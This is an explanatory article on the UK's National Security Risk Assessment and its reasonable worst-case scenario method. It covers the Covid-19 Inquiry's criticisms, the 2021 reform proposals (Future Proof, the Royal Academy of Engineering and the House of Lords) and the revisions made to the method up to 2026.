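# UK national risk assessment and the reasonable worst-case method for extreme risks

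## How the reasonable worst-case method works, and what Covid-19 exposed

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. Since 2008 the government has also published an open version, the National Risk Register (NRR). Both cover emergencies ranging from floods and power cuts to terrorist attacks and pandemics. Ministries, local emergency planners and infrastructure companies use them to decide what to prepare for. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 and has 95 entries, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

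For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the event they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Officials use the scenario for planning and don't intend it as a forecast, though critics have long worried that people read it as one.

A lead government department owns each risk, writes the scenario, scores it and leads the planning. The health department owns pandemics, for example. In the years before Covid-19, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, ran the process and challenged the departments' work. The secretariat used to keep one assessment of domestic emergencies over five years and another of wider security risks over twenty, but merged them into a single NSRA in 2019, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024),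 the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic that Hallett chairs.

### From a risk to a place on the matrix

The most detailed account of the procedure is an undated internal guide from the secretariat's time, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence. A department that wanted to add a risk wrote a rationale citing original sources, and a cross-government steering group discussed it. The risk had to qualify as a civil emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or pose a serious threat to national security, and it had to do considerable harm. It also had to be a credible possibility within two years. This generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence that somebody had the intent and means to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable to it.

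The last test was whether the scenario was representative. The secretariat did not want several scenarios with very similar consequences, so the steering group asked whether a new one would have consequences that no existing scenario covered, or was much more likely than an existing one with similar effects. The reasoning is that many emergencies fill hospitals or cut off power, and responders need much the same equipment and people whatever the cause. One scenario can therefore represent a group of events, provided they all call for the same preparations.

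Risks that failed a test went onto a list for later review. Some were listed because they were too improbable or too mild, and others because there was too little evidence to assess them.

Once a risk was included in the assessment, its owner wrote the scenario. It had to be a "challenging yet plausible" version of the event, based on intelligence, data or historical precedent. The secretariat insisted on a common standard of severity because it would otherwise have been comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

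Departments then score each scenario. The methodology chapter of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) sets out the current scales, which match those in the 2023 edition. Likelihood means the percentage chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because threats from attackers change faster. For accidents and hazards, departments estimate likelihood from data and modelling. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and convert the result into a percentage.

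Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (such as public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Departments score each dimension from 0 to 5, and these scores are combined into an overall score. Outside experts then challenge the evidence and the scores.

| Score | Chance in the period | Register's verbal label | Deaths | Economic cost |
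|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | remote chance | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | remote chance | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | remote chance | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | highly unlikely | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | from "unlikely" to "almost certain" | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Accounts of the 2026 edition use conflicting terms for the same probability band. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* calls a 5–25% chance "highly unlikely", while *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity managers, describes risks in that band as having a "high likelihood". Both terms have official backing. "Highly unlikely" appears in the registers' own table and comes from a yardstick that intelligence analysts use for absolute probabilities.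 But the UK government's 2026 guide labels the same band "High", and Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local resilience partnership, labels the five bands from "very low" to "very high". These low-to-high labels make sense only as a ranking against other risks in the register, nearly all of which are improbable, so it is safer to quote the percentage.

Finally, officials plot each risk on a matrix with likelihood along one side and impact up the other. Both scales are logarithmic. Each likelihood column represents chances about five times greater than the one before, so the matrix can show both very rare and fairly common events. According to the internal guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released, risks in the red part of the matrix were likely to need their own plan, while planners could cover milder ones with general arrangements for consequences common to several risks.

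### The likely case, the bad case and the tail

A reasonable worst case is more severe than the central estimate, which is the outcome judged most likely or the average over all possible outcomes, but less severe than the tail, the improbable outcomes at the far end of the range. For example, most river floods are local and short, but the scenario in the UK government's 2026 guide is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Worse floods are possible, but the method excludes them by design to keep planning proportionate.

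The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the web version of the 2023 method, sets no percentile beyond which a scenario stops being reasonable. Officials discount "highly unlikely variations", but the department and its experts decide what counts as highly unlikely. Two departments could draw the line in quite different places, and a reader of the matrix could not tell.

The matrix loses more information at its edges. Each level on the fatality scale starts at about five times as many deaths as the one below, but the top level, 5, covers everything above 1,000. The Cabinet Office's 2023 pandemic scenario allowed for up to 840,000 deaths. It scores 5, as would a disaster that killed 1,100 people or ten million, but it would score 9 if the scale continued in steps of five. On the 2026 matrix, the pandemic shares a cell with a failure of the water supply. The water supply risk was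 in the bottom row, "minor", a year earlier, and rose after officials reassessed its effects on essential services. The two risks may both belong among the top priorities, but the matrix doesn't show that the pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

The lowest likelihood band, "under 0.2%" over five years, is similarly broad. It extends down to the threshold for inclusion, a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, or about 0.005% over five years. The band therefore spans a factor of forty, while the three above it each span about five. Hazards below the threshold are excluded, however bad they would be. An event with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing everyone in the country would be left out, even though that averages more than 300 deaths a year over time. A risk with a 5% chance over five years of killing 200 people would easily qualify for the register, with an average of about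 two deaths a year.

This matters a good deal to anyone who uses the matrix to decide how much to spend on preventing one disaster compared with another. It matters less for emergency planning, which the matrix was built for. A planner deciding whether a risk needs its own plan would gain little from a sixth or a ninth point on the scale, and the longer entries describe how large each scenario is.

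The different time periods add a smaller distortion. A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year, but over five years it is about 2% a year, so an attack can be in the same column as an accident even when the attack is two and a half times as frequent.

### Two numbers that do not multiply

Hallett reproduces a note on pandemic influenza, the government's highest risk, from Matt Hancock's first-day briefing as health secretary in July 2018. Officials put the likelihood of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. A 3% annual chance comes to about 14% over five years (1 − 0.97⁵).

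The 3% is the annual chance of any influenza pandemic, mild or severe, but the 750,000 is the death toll from a very bad one, so their product, 22,500 deaths a year, is not Britain's average toll from pandemics. To calculate the average, one would multiply the chance of each level of severity by its death toll and add up the results.

If, to take an invented figure, one pandemic in ten were as bad as the reasonable worst case, the annual chance of the worst case would be 0.3%, or about 1.5% over five years. That would score 3 for likelihood on today's scale, compared with 4 for any pandemic. The worst case would then account for an average of 2,250 deaths a year, and milder pandemics would add some more.

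The registers define the likelihood score as the chance of the specific scenario, not of the whole class of event. The pandemic score may not fit this definition. In its 2026 guide, the UK government gives a 5–25% chance over five years of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen in which up to half the population falls ill. If pandemics occur at the 2018 rate of 3% a year, at least a third of them would have to be that severe for the chance to reach even the bottom of that range. Officials may now think pandemics are more frequent than they did in 2018, since the new entry covers more than influenza, or the score may still combine the chance of any pandemic with the harm of a severe one.

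### The pandemic scenarios before 2020

Before Covid-19, the national assessments had two scenarios for human infectious disease: pandemic influenza and an emerging infectious disease. The second in practice meant an outbreak of a dangerous but containable disease. Hallett set out the assumptions from three successive assessments.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
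|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019, officials were planning for 820,000 deaths if a new disease was influenza and 200 if it was anything else. They had no scenario for a death toll in between, or for a pandemic caused by a virus other than influenza.

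The small numbers came from SARS, the coronavirus that spread from 2002 to 2003 before health authorities contained it. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that a similar event was probable, but said it could not estimate its likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department nevertheless based the scenario on SARS alone. Hallett calls this a significant error, because the scenario implied that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to become a pandemic.

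The two scenarios also differed in their assumptions about the response. For influenza, officials left countermeasures out, reasoning that their effect would depend on the virus. For the emerging disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would quickly bring the outbreak under control. Neither scenario covered a virus that spread like influenza but that a country might slow with tracing, isolation and distancing on a very large scale.

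The preparations were doubtful even for the smaller scenario. Between 2008 and 2019, the national assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for it, the government produced no UK-wide plan for SARS or any comparable disease. Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

### The Inquiry's diagnosis

Hallett identified five flaws in how the UK assessed risk. Three directly concern scenario design: planners relied on a single pandemic scenario, treated its death toll as something to cope with rather than prevent, and took little account of how one emergency sets off others. The other two, the neglect of already vulnerable people and the weak link between assessment and strategy, go well beyond scenario design.

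There had been a reasonable case for a single scenario. The UK government explained in 2023 that any new pathogen that spreads through the air is likely to resemble influenza in its speed and in the lack of easy countermeasures, so plans for the two should overlap considerably. The secretariat's test of representativeness follows the same reasoning, and a coronavirus pandemic might well have failed it because its consequences were similar to those of a more likely event. But events with similar consequences can need different preparations. Mass testing and tracing were worth having against the coronavirus, and the influenza plans gave nobody a reason to build them.

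Katharine Hammond, who directed the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach in her evidence. She said it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen, and that the system was meant to use risk assessment to identify capabilities the government could adapt quickly to events. She also said that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity". This is a fair argument against writing many scenarios for every risk, because each one needs data, scoring and expert review. But it explains less well what went wrong in this case, because one more scenario, for a new respiratory virus at pandemic scale, would have filled the gap, and the government itself ranked pandemics as its highest risk.

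Hallett wants a range of scenarios, running up to the reasonable worst case and beyond it, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended in its 2021 review of the method. She also recalls that Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, was uneasy about reasonable worst-case scenarios because people might mistake them for predictions, when each was only one scenario to plan against. The government now includes that caution in its definition of a reasonable worst-case scenario. A second scenario would do more than the caution does, because planners given only one set of numbers have to use it.

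Hallett rejected some witnesses' argument that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. She found that SARS and later MERS, both coronaviruses, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and that the health department and the secretariat made a fundamental error by leaving it out of the assessments. She accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to include a smaller SARS-like scenario. She also quoted the former minister Sir Oliver Letwin: "Fore-knowledge is never complete: surprises occur". She therefore criticised officials for never assessing what would happen if a coronavirus spread widely, even after they had seen two dangerous ones in under twenty years, rather than for failing to predict Covid-19 itself.

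The second flaw concerns prevention. Hancock told the Inquiry that the register assumed large numbers of people would fall ill, which he called a failure of "doctrine". John Edmunds, an infectious disease modeller, traced the failure to the scenario, which assumed little mitigation. Professor Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed with the criticism. He thought the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was sensible to have a plan in case everything else failed.

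Whitty's distinction seems right. An unmitigated scenario is useful for judging how bad things could get, and the Cabinet Office kept the assumption of no mitigation for its 2023 pandemic scenario. But when planners treat the unmitigated figure as the situation they will have to manage, they prepare for illness and death on that scale and neglect measures that might reduce it.

Professor Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had raised this problem before the pandemic. He wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the national assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but that their use of it for decisions about prevention varied. He raised the point twice more in 2014. According to minutes from March 2017, the board overseeing the next assessment thought it admirable to support decisions about prevention,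 but did not want this to make the document less agile.

The third flaw is that the NSRA assessed only single events, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the internal guide states. Departments could note linked risks, which share a cause or cause one another, and compound risks, where one event makes another more damaging, but no combination received a score. In July 2019, about six months before the pandemic, Walport's successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond that the method did not capture these connections well enough. She agreed that it was something to explore.

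Covid-19 set off such a chain of effects, much of it through the government's own response. A lockdown protects health but damages the economy, and borrowing to pay for emergency support can limit what the state later spends on health care. The pandemic scenario included none of these effects because it assumed no countermeasures. In April 2022 a new government board on pandemic capabilities noted that the assessments still did not fully assess the risks of measures such as lockdown, although lockdown had helped to cause a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, the largest on record.

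## The 2021 proposals for reform: Future Proof, the engineers' review and the House of Lords

In 2021, during the pandemic, three groups made many of the criticisms that Hallett made in her 2024 report. All three thought the National Security Risk Assessment dealt badly with improbable disasters. They disagreed about the remedy, particularly about what to do when nobody can estimate a likelihood well.

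The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published the earliest proposals on 2 June in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021). It argued that spending tens of millions of pounds would make the UK much more resilient to global disasters. Its eleven authors included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, and Angus Mercer, the centre's chief executive. Most of the others worked at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that studied catastrophic risks.

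In January 2021 the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The engineers consulted more than 130 stakeholders in lead government departments, other public bodies and local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and other local bodies. They also compiled 17 case studies, including the scenarios that Shell and National Grid use to plan for changes in energy. Their 13 recommendations appear in *Building resilience*, a longer account that the academy published afterwards.

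A House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Arbuthnot gathered the most evidence, from 85 witnesses and 99 written submissions. Its members also read the "Official-Sensitive" version of the assessment, the less secret of the two. They used it to check their conclusions but did not discuss its contents in their report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published on 3 December 2021.

### Two definitions of an extreme risk

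*Future Proof* reserved the term "extreme risk" for threats with a global reach. These included global catastrophes, for which researchers often use a rough threshold of 10% of the human population killed, and existential catastrophes, which would cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Covid-19 fell far short of 10%, but the paper's reference to preparing for the "next extreme risk event" implied that the pandemic had been one. The Lords committee set a lower threshold, counting any high-impact event, even a regional one, that would do widespread damage to society and keep the government from achieving its strategic objectives.

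*Future Proof* gives only one probability of catastrophe, Ord's own estimate, from the book *The Precipice*, of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord and colleagues gave no calculation for it, and it is best read as one researcher's judgement. Spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.18% a year, or 0.9% over five years, which would score 2 out of 5 for likelihood on today's scale. Even if Ord's figure were a hundred times too high, these risks taken together would still pass the 1 in 100,000 test for inclusion in the register. The obstacles to including them are that nobody can support a number with much evidence, and that the total probability is divided among many separate scenarios.

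### Blind spots in the assessment

According to the Lords committee, the department that wrote each reasonable worst-case scenario consulted experts, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. Expert groups convened by the secretariat then reviewed the scenario. Finally, the government's chief scientific adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers signed off the whole assessment. The committee still regarded the scenario as a "subjective judgement".

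Nearly everyone who checked that judgement worked for the government or owed their appointment to it. Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that scrutinised the natural hazards, said some of those bodies lacked the clearance to review the classified parts. Leigh Pomlett, who spoke for the supply chain industry, had never heard of the risk register. Roger Hargreaves, the secretariat's director, accepted that finding independent challenge was probably the top priority for the next round. After reading the restricted version, the committee concluded that much of it did not need to be secret, and proposed publishing everything except what would directly endanger national security.

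Witnesses also criticised the time horizon, which was then two years. Hargreaves defended it, arguing that uncertainty grows further into the future. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee wanted a five-year assessment, updated every year, and a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks and the most significant risks.

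A longer horizon hardly changes how rare, stable risks rank against each other. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 2% chance over two years and a 14% chance over fifteen, but the chances of other such events rise in about the same proportion. The horizon matters more for growing risks and for protective measures that take longer than two years to build. The engineers proposed basing how often each risk is reviewed on how fast it changes, so cyber attacks would be reviewed much more often than floods. They also wanted a separate process for chronic risks, because a slow decline has no obvious worst-case event to score.

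All three groups wanted the assessment to cover in more detail how well the country could cope, and the engineers and peers also wanted it to cover connections between risks. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor who models infrastructure, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures tested in one study caused failures in other systems. In another study, 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure at risk of flooding. An assessment that counted only flooded homes would miss most of the people affected. The engineers recommended a cross-government study to map these links, and the committee wanted scenarios for cascading failures based on infrastructure models. Lisk warned that no country had yet managed to do this seamlessly.

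### Should likelihood count for less?

The committee's most serious objection to the matrix was that it might give users false confidence about likelihood. For many risks, especially attacks, the plausible range of likelihood spans at least a factor of ten, so each could belong in any of two or three columns. Vallance warned decision-makers against reading priorities directly off the matrix, but Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, saw merit in matching funding to a risk's position on it.

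The engineers went further, advising that decisions be based on impact and preparedness, "with less focus on likelihood", as summarised in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. They also outlined a replacement for the matrix, with impact on one axis and preparedness on the other. For flooding, planners would start with several scenarios that differed in location, duration and knock-on effects. They would record how bad each consequence could get without mitigation, then judge how well existing prevention, response and recovery measures would work.

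Risks with high impact and low preparedness would get attention first. They would move across the matrix as preparations improved, so the government could see whether its work was having any effect. The Royal Academy of Engineering tried the approach in a workshop on flooding, with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency, and recommended a pilot on a single risk.

Preparedness is a useful addition, since there is little point in spending more on a danger the country can already handle. But the poor quality of likelihood estimates does not by itself justify giving likelihood less weight. Suppose two disasters would each cost £10 billion and the country is equally unprepared for both, but one has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year and the other a 1 in 50,000 chance. The engineers' matrix would put both at the same point, even though a measure that halved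 the damage would save an average of £100 million a year in the first case and £100,000 in the second.

Even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of ten in the direction that narrows the gap, making the true chances 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, the measure would still be worth ten times as much against the likelier disaster. If the original estimates had been 1 in 200 and 1 in 400, errors of that size could easily have put the two disasters in the wrong order. Poor estimates are therefore a reason to use likelihood coarsely, by giving ranges and ignoring small differences.

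Uncertainty about a risk's likelihood is also no reason to treat the risk as small. If experts think a disaster's annual chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200, which is roughly half the higher estimate but 50 times the lower one. This supports the critics' complaint that the assessment neglected uncertain risks, but the argument relies on estimates of likelihood.

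If planners stopped using likelihood, they would need another way to avoid paying to prepare for every conceivable disaster. The engineers proposed considering any risk with a "non-zero likelihood", which excludes almost nothing. To choose between precautions, they relied on "least-regrets" decisions, which look reasonable across many possible futures, and on measures that help with several disasters at once. These methods are sensible for choosing cheap precautions, but they offer little guidance on whether to buy an expensive one that would help with only one disaster.

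The academy conceded much of this. It accepted that likelihood was useful for natural hazards, and for risks where the response could not be scaled up quickly. The second exception is a large one. A government that can recruit call handlers in a week can wait for a warning, but it has to pay for a flood barrier or a vaccine factory years in advance, and needs some idea of the odds first. The academy also warned against neglecting likely risks just because the country was well prepared for them. It suggested that the new matrix might also show likelihood, but did not investigate how.

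The House of Lords committee proposed the better solution, which was to keep the matrix of impact and likelihood and add one of impact and vulnerability. But neither matrix contains all three things a spending decision needs: the chance of the disaster, the harm it would do, and how much a given measure would reduce either.

### Better scenarios or general resilience

Because disasters are so hard to predict, the committee wanted the government to build "generalised resilience", or readiness for whatever happens, instead of trying to forecast and mitigate individual risks. Sir Oliver Letwin, the former minister, asked for flexible responses "that do not depend on having guessed what will happen". Other witnesses blamed the pursuit of efficiency for removing the spare capacity that a system needs when something unexpected goes wrong.

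The engineers had more confidence in scenarios, provided there were several for each major risk. They found that the 2019 method implicitly assumed a country equipped for the reasonable worst case could also manage milder and more likely versions, and they thought planners should question this. Three current and former chief scientific advisers also told the Lords committee that the assessment should explore more than one scenario.

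The pandemic scenarios failed partly because they lacked variety, but there is evidence that another scenario would not have been enough unless someone was required to act on it. In February 2016, almost four years before Covid-19, officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a large UK outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus. The lessons covered the choice between quarantine and self-isolation, training in protective equipment, and plans for sampling in the community. The same year, Exercise Cygnus found that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. Karen Reddin, who took part in it, told the committee that the EU referendum and Brexit competed for attention and that there was a "lack of will" to act on the lessons.

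General resilience, such as spare hospital beds and trained staff, would help in many emergencies, but deciding how much to pay for requires an idea of how bad those emergencies could be. Under the existing system, officials already did some of this by combining the common consequences of the scenarios, with their maximum plausible scale and duration, into planning assumptions for generic plans.

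Responding to some disasters also requires particular equipment. The committee's own example of a risk best met by resilience was a severe solar storm, which could damage electricity grid transformers. The UK would have about 12 hours' notice, but would learn how severe the storm was only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. Repairs could take weeks or months. General resilience would help people through the blackout, but spare transformers would shorten it. A government is unlikely to stock them unless it has considered solar storms or a very similar risk.

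The committee's detailed proposals were more moderate than its opening argument. It wanted to organise the assessment around common consequences, with a shorter list of very severe risks that needed specialised plans. Tim Watson, a cyber security professor, summarised the case for doing both when he told the committee that listing specific dangers was worthwhile, but that optimising for the list often damaged the ability to cope with anything else. The committee also wanted several scenarios wherever a risk could take different forms, and it proposed grouping risks by the kind of management they required, using a scheme by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. One of Renn's classes contains dangers such as nuclear accidents, which have a high impact and a low probability, and another contains floods and earthquakes, whose impact is high but whose likelihood is very uncertain.

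### What Future Proof proposed to buy

Ord and colleagues concentrated on biological threats and AI because they thought policymakers gave these risks much less attention than climate change or nuclear weapons. They costed ten of their proposals.

| Area | Proposal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | One body responsible for preparing for all biological threats | £1m a year |
| Biosecurity | Leadership council and a liaison officer between scientists and security agencies | £1m a year |
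| Biosecurity | Prize for a tool to interpret genetic data from patients | £3m, once |
| AI | Monitoring and anticipating AI progress | £0.6m a year |
| AI | Scheme to bring technical experts into government and Parliament | £1.5m a year |
| AI | Stress tests of computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £0.2m a year |
| Risk management | New system of oversight, including a chief risk officer | £8.3m a year |
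| Risk management | "Red team" to look for weaknesses through scenario exercises | £0.8m a year |
| Risk management | Safety regulator for military software | £5m a year |
| Research | Free computing power for AI safety and socially beneficial uses of AI | £35m a year |

These add up to £53.4 million a year, plus the prize, and about two-thirds of the annual sum would go on computing power. Future Proof compared such amounts with the cost of Covid-19, which it put at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. On those figures, the package would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of another such loss by about 1 in 5,600. That seems a modest reduction, but Future Proof did not estimate how large the reduction would be, and the case for preparing even against very uncertain disasters still depends on likelihood.

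The prize was for software to support clinical metagenomics, a technique that sequences all the DNA in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens. At roughly £100 a sample, it might identify a new virus in the first few patients. It would work even if nobody had predicted the pathogen, so it combines some of the advantages of a specific plan with some of those of general resilience. Future Proof also recommended that DNA synthesis companies screen every order for dangerous pathogens, with regulation if the industry did not do so voluntarily.

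The group divided AI risks into misuse, accidents, and slower changes to society such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power. They also regarded a human-level AI whose goals conflicted with human values as an extreme risk, and cited a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040. They asked the government to commit to keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons and persuade other countries to do the same. They also asked the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which was so strict that no system in existence or under development would meet it.

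Future Proof also called for more public research on getting AI systems to learn the intended goals, making them reliable in unfamiliar conditions, understanding their internal workings, and proving they are safe enough for high-stakes uses. Most of these measures would help the government monitor, test and restrain AI. The report did not include a worst-case scenario for an AI disaster that officials could have scored or planned against.

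*Future Proof* and the Lords report blamed the Treasury for some of the neglect of rare disasters. The Treasury's appraisal rules discount future benefits by 3.5% a year, so £100 of damage avoided in 30 years counts as about £36 today. *Future Proof* called for a lower rate. The Lords committee called for a target for spending on resilience, citing research that puts the average benefits of reducing disaster risk at about four times the costs. This is a good argument for spending more in general, but an average across many projects cannot show that a precaution against a very rare disaster is worth the money.

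### Who would check the departments

The fate of the lessons from Alice and Cygnus suggests that the method was only part of the problem. The secretariat could not formally audit departments' plans. Ord and colleagues proposed a system they described as standard practice in industry. Small units in the departments would manage extreme risks day to day. A Government Office of Risk Management, preferably an extension of the secretariat, would supervise them under a chief risk officer, who could assign risks to ministers and hold them to account. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the whole system and answer to Parliament. It would have an endowment to protect it from spending cuts.

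The Lords committee also called for a chief risk officer, but wanted the officer to be independent of government, whereas *Future Proof* proposed one with authority inside it. The committee's officer would lead an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, separate from the departments, that would set standards, audit the country's preparedness, commission research and keep a library of lessons from exercises and emergencies. The secretariat would continue to produce the risk assessment.

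Letwin told the committee that a resilience minister would not be enough, because nobody of sufficient rank would take the job and tell the chancellor to spend money on "something that is not happening". An auditor might have the same difficulty, since it can embarrass a government but cannot make it spend money. The committee tried to get round this by basing its proposed spending target on the capabilities the new office identified as necessary.

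The government replied to the Lords report on 17 March 2022. The academy, citing that reply, reported that officials had applied many of the engineers' recommendations in the 2021/22 assessment.

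## How the method was revised from 2022 to 2026

In autumn 2022 officials completed the first NSRA since the 2021 reviews. They kept the basic procedure but changed which risks they assessed and how far ahead they looked. In August 2023 they published far more of the assessment than before.

### The 2023 register

Until the 2023 edition, the public register differed from the classified assessment in structure and content. The UK government then made openness the default, and officials withheld details only for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2023 edition covered 89 risks in nine themes.

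The pandemic entry suggests that the openness was real, because it has the same scenario and figures as the classified 2022 pages that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence. It mainly omits the detailed scoring. On the classified pages, a pandemic with 840,000 deaths scores 103 out of 145 for impact, and an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease with about 500 deaths scores 48. The public matrix shows these scores as 5 and 4. Officials with clearance therefore had a finer scale than the public, but it still didn't show how much worse a pandemic would be.

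Officials also grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. This can be misleading because, if one attack scored 1 for likelihood and another scored 5, the pair would appear as a 3, meaning a 1–5% chance, although the chance of at least one of them happening would be over 25%.

The 2023 register left out the chronic risks that the 2020 edition had included, and lengthened the time horizon for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. A longer horizon raises some scores even when the danger hasn't changed, which may explain part of the increase in likelihood that the 2022 NSRA recorded for both pandemics and emerging diseases.

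After Covid-19, officials added a measure of damage to the government's ability to deliver services and updated existing ones, such as disruption to education. They also included more than one scenario for a risk if its variations would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning. Human pandemics had one scenario, flooding had three (coastal, river and surface water), and animal disease had four, because foot and mouth disease, avian influenza, African swine fever and African horse sickness call for different preparations.

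### A generic pandemic

The government said it had made the pandemic scenario more generic to reflect the lessons of Covid-19. In the new version, half the population falls ill, and of those, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. That comes to about 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. Like the earlier influenza scenario, it assumes no mitigation.

These figures are very close to the old ones for influenza. An earlier classified assessment, also among the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence, likewise assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms. The death tolls in the 2016 and 2019 assessments both work out at exactly 2.5% of casualties. The new death toll appears to come from applying the influenza scenario to a slightly larger population.

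The wording of the public entry is further evidence that the scenario is less generic than the government's description implies. *Pandemic*, the Cabinet Office's web version of the entry, describes a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", which is close to a contradiction, and later says the scenario represents an influenza-like illness. Officials concentrated on respiratory disease because experts think it the most likely cause of the next pandemic, judging by those since 1900.

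The entry improved in other ways. Officials listed three variations: a new coronavirus, a new enterovirus (a family of usually mild viruses that can cause serious illness if they infect the nervous system) and a new sexually transmitted infection. They also listed the capabilities a response would need, including isolation of suspected cases and contact tracing that could expand quickly. The public version adds large-scale testing, stocks of protective equipment and border measures.

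However, the pandemic entry doesn't estimate how many contacts would need tracing. The separate scenario for an emerging infectious disease does, with up to 200,000. In that scenario, the outbreak begins with up to ten imported cases and grows to as many as 2,000, a quarter of them fatal, before border measures, isolation and contact tracing end it within six months. Officials assumed that people would have visible symptoms by the time they could infect others. If containment failed, the pandemic entry would apply.

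Officials therefore still had no scored scenario for a disease that escapes containment but that a country slows through testing, tracing and distancing, a gap Covid-19 had exposed.

### Continuous updates and a separate list of chronic risks

The Cabinet Office then moved from periodic assessments to what it calls a dynamic process, in which departments update risks several times a year as evidence or circumstances change. The *National Risk Register 2025*, published on 16 January 2025, was the first edition to draw on this process.

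That edition still had 89 risks. The UK government listed changes to 11 entries since 2023, but only three involved new scores. Officials lowered the likelihood of conventional attacks on infrastructure, raised the impact of African swine fever, and moved disruption to global oil trade routes from the 0.2–1% band to the 1–5% band. By July 2026 a conflict in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report on resilience policy, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The change to the oil risk looks sensible in hindsight, but one event can't show whether 1–5% was the right estimate.

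The pandemic was not among the 11 changes. Frequent updates help most with risks that change quickly, such as cyber attacks. They are less likely to correct a badly designed scenario, because there may be no new event to prompt a review.

Officials moved chronic risks out of the NSRA because these need long-term policy more than an emergency response. The move could have led people to take them less seriously. Antimicrobial resistance, in which infections evolve to survive treatment, was among those removed from the register's main entries. The government estimated that resistance caused 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, over seven times the number that puts an acute risk at the top level for fatalities.

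For almost two years the public had only short descriptions of a few chronic risks. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), published on 8 July, covers 26 risks in seven themes. By the 2026 register, departments also had to show at every update how chronic risks affected their acute ones. The engineers had asked in 2021 for a separate process for chronic risks. But officials assess chronic and acute risks with different methods, so neither list helps much in deciding whether money would do more good against antimicrobial resistance or floods.

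### Recommendation 3 and the government's answer

In her first report, in July 2024, Hallett asked the UK government and the devolved administrations to develop a new approach that moved away from "a reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios" (Recommendation 3, which had six parts). The UK government (2025) replied in January 2025 and reported on progress in July 2025 and July 2026.

| What the Inquiry wanted assessed | Government's answer, January 2025 | Reported progress |
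|---|---|---|
| A wider range of scenarios | Keep one benchmark, but show variations more prominently | Method review considering multiple scenarios (July 2026) |
| Prevention and mitigation | State the assumptions behind assessments more clearly | Expert groups challenging assumptions (July 2025) |
| Combined effects of several risks | Analysis of linked risks, begun in 2023, and a digital tool to show connections | Tool available in the Cabinet Office and on test for other departments (July 2025) |
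| Long-term risks | Separate assessment of chronic risks | Public analysis of 26 risks (July 2025) |
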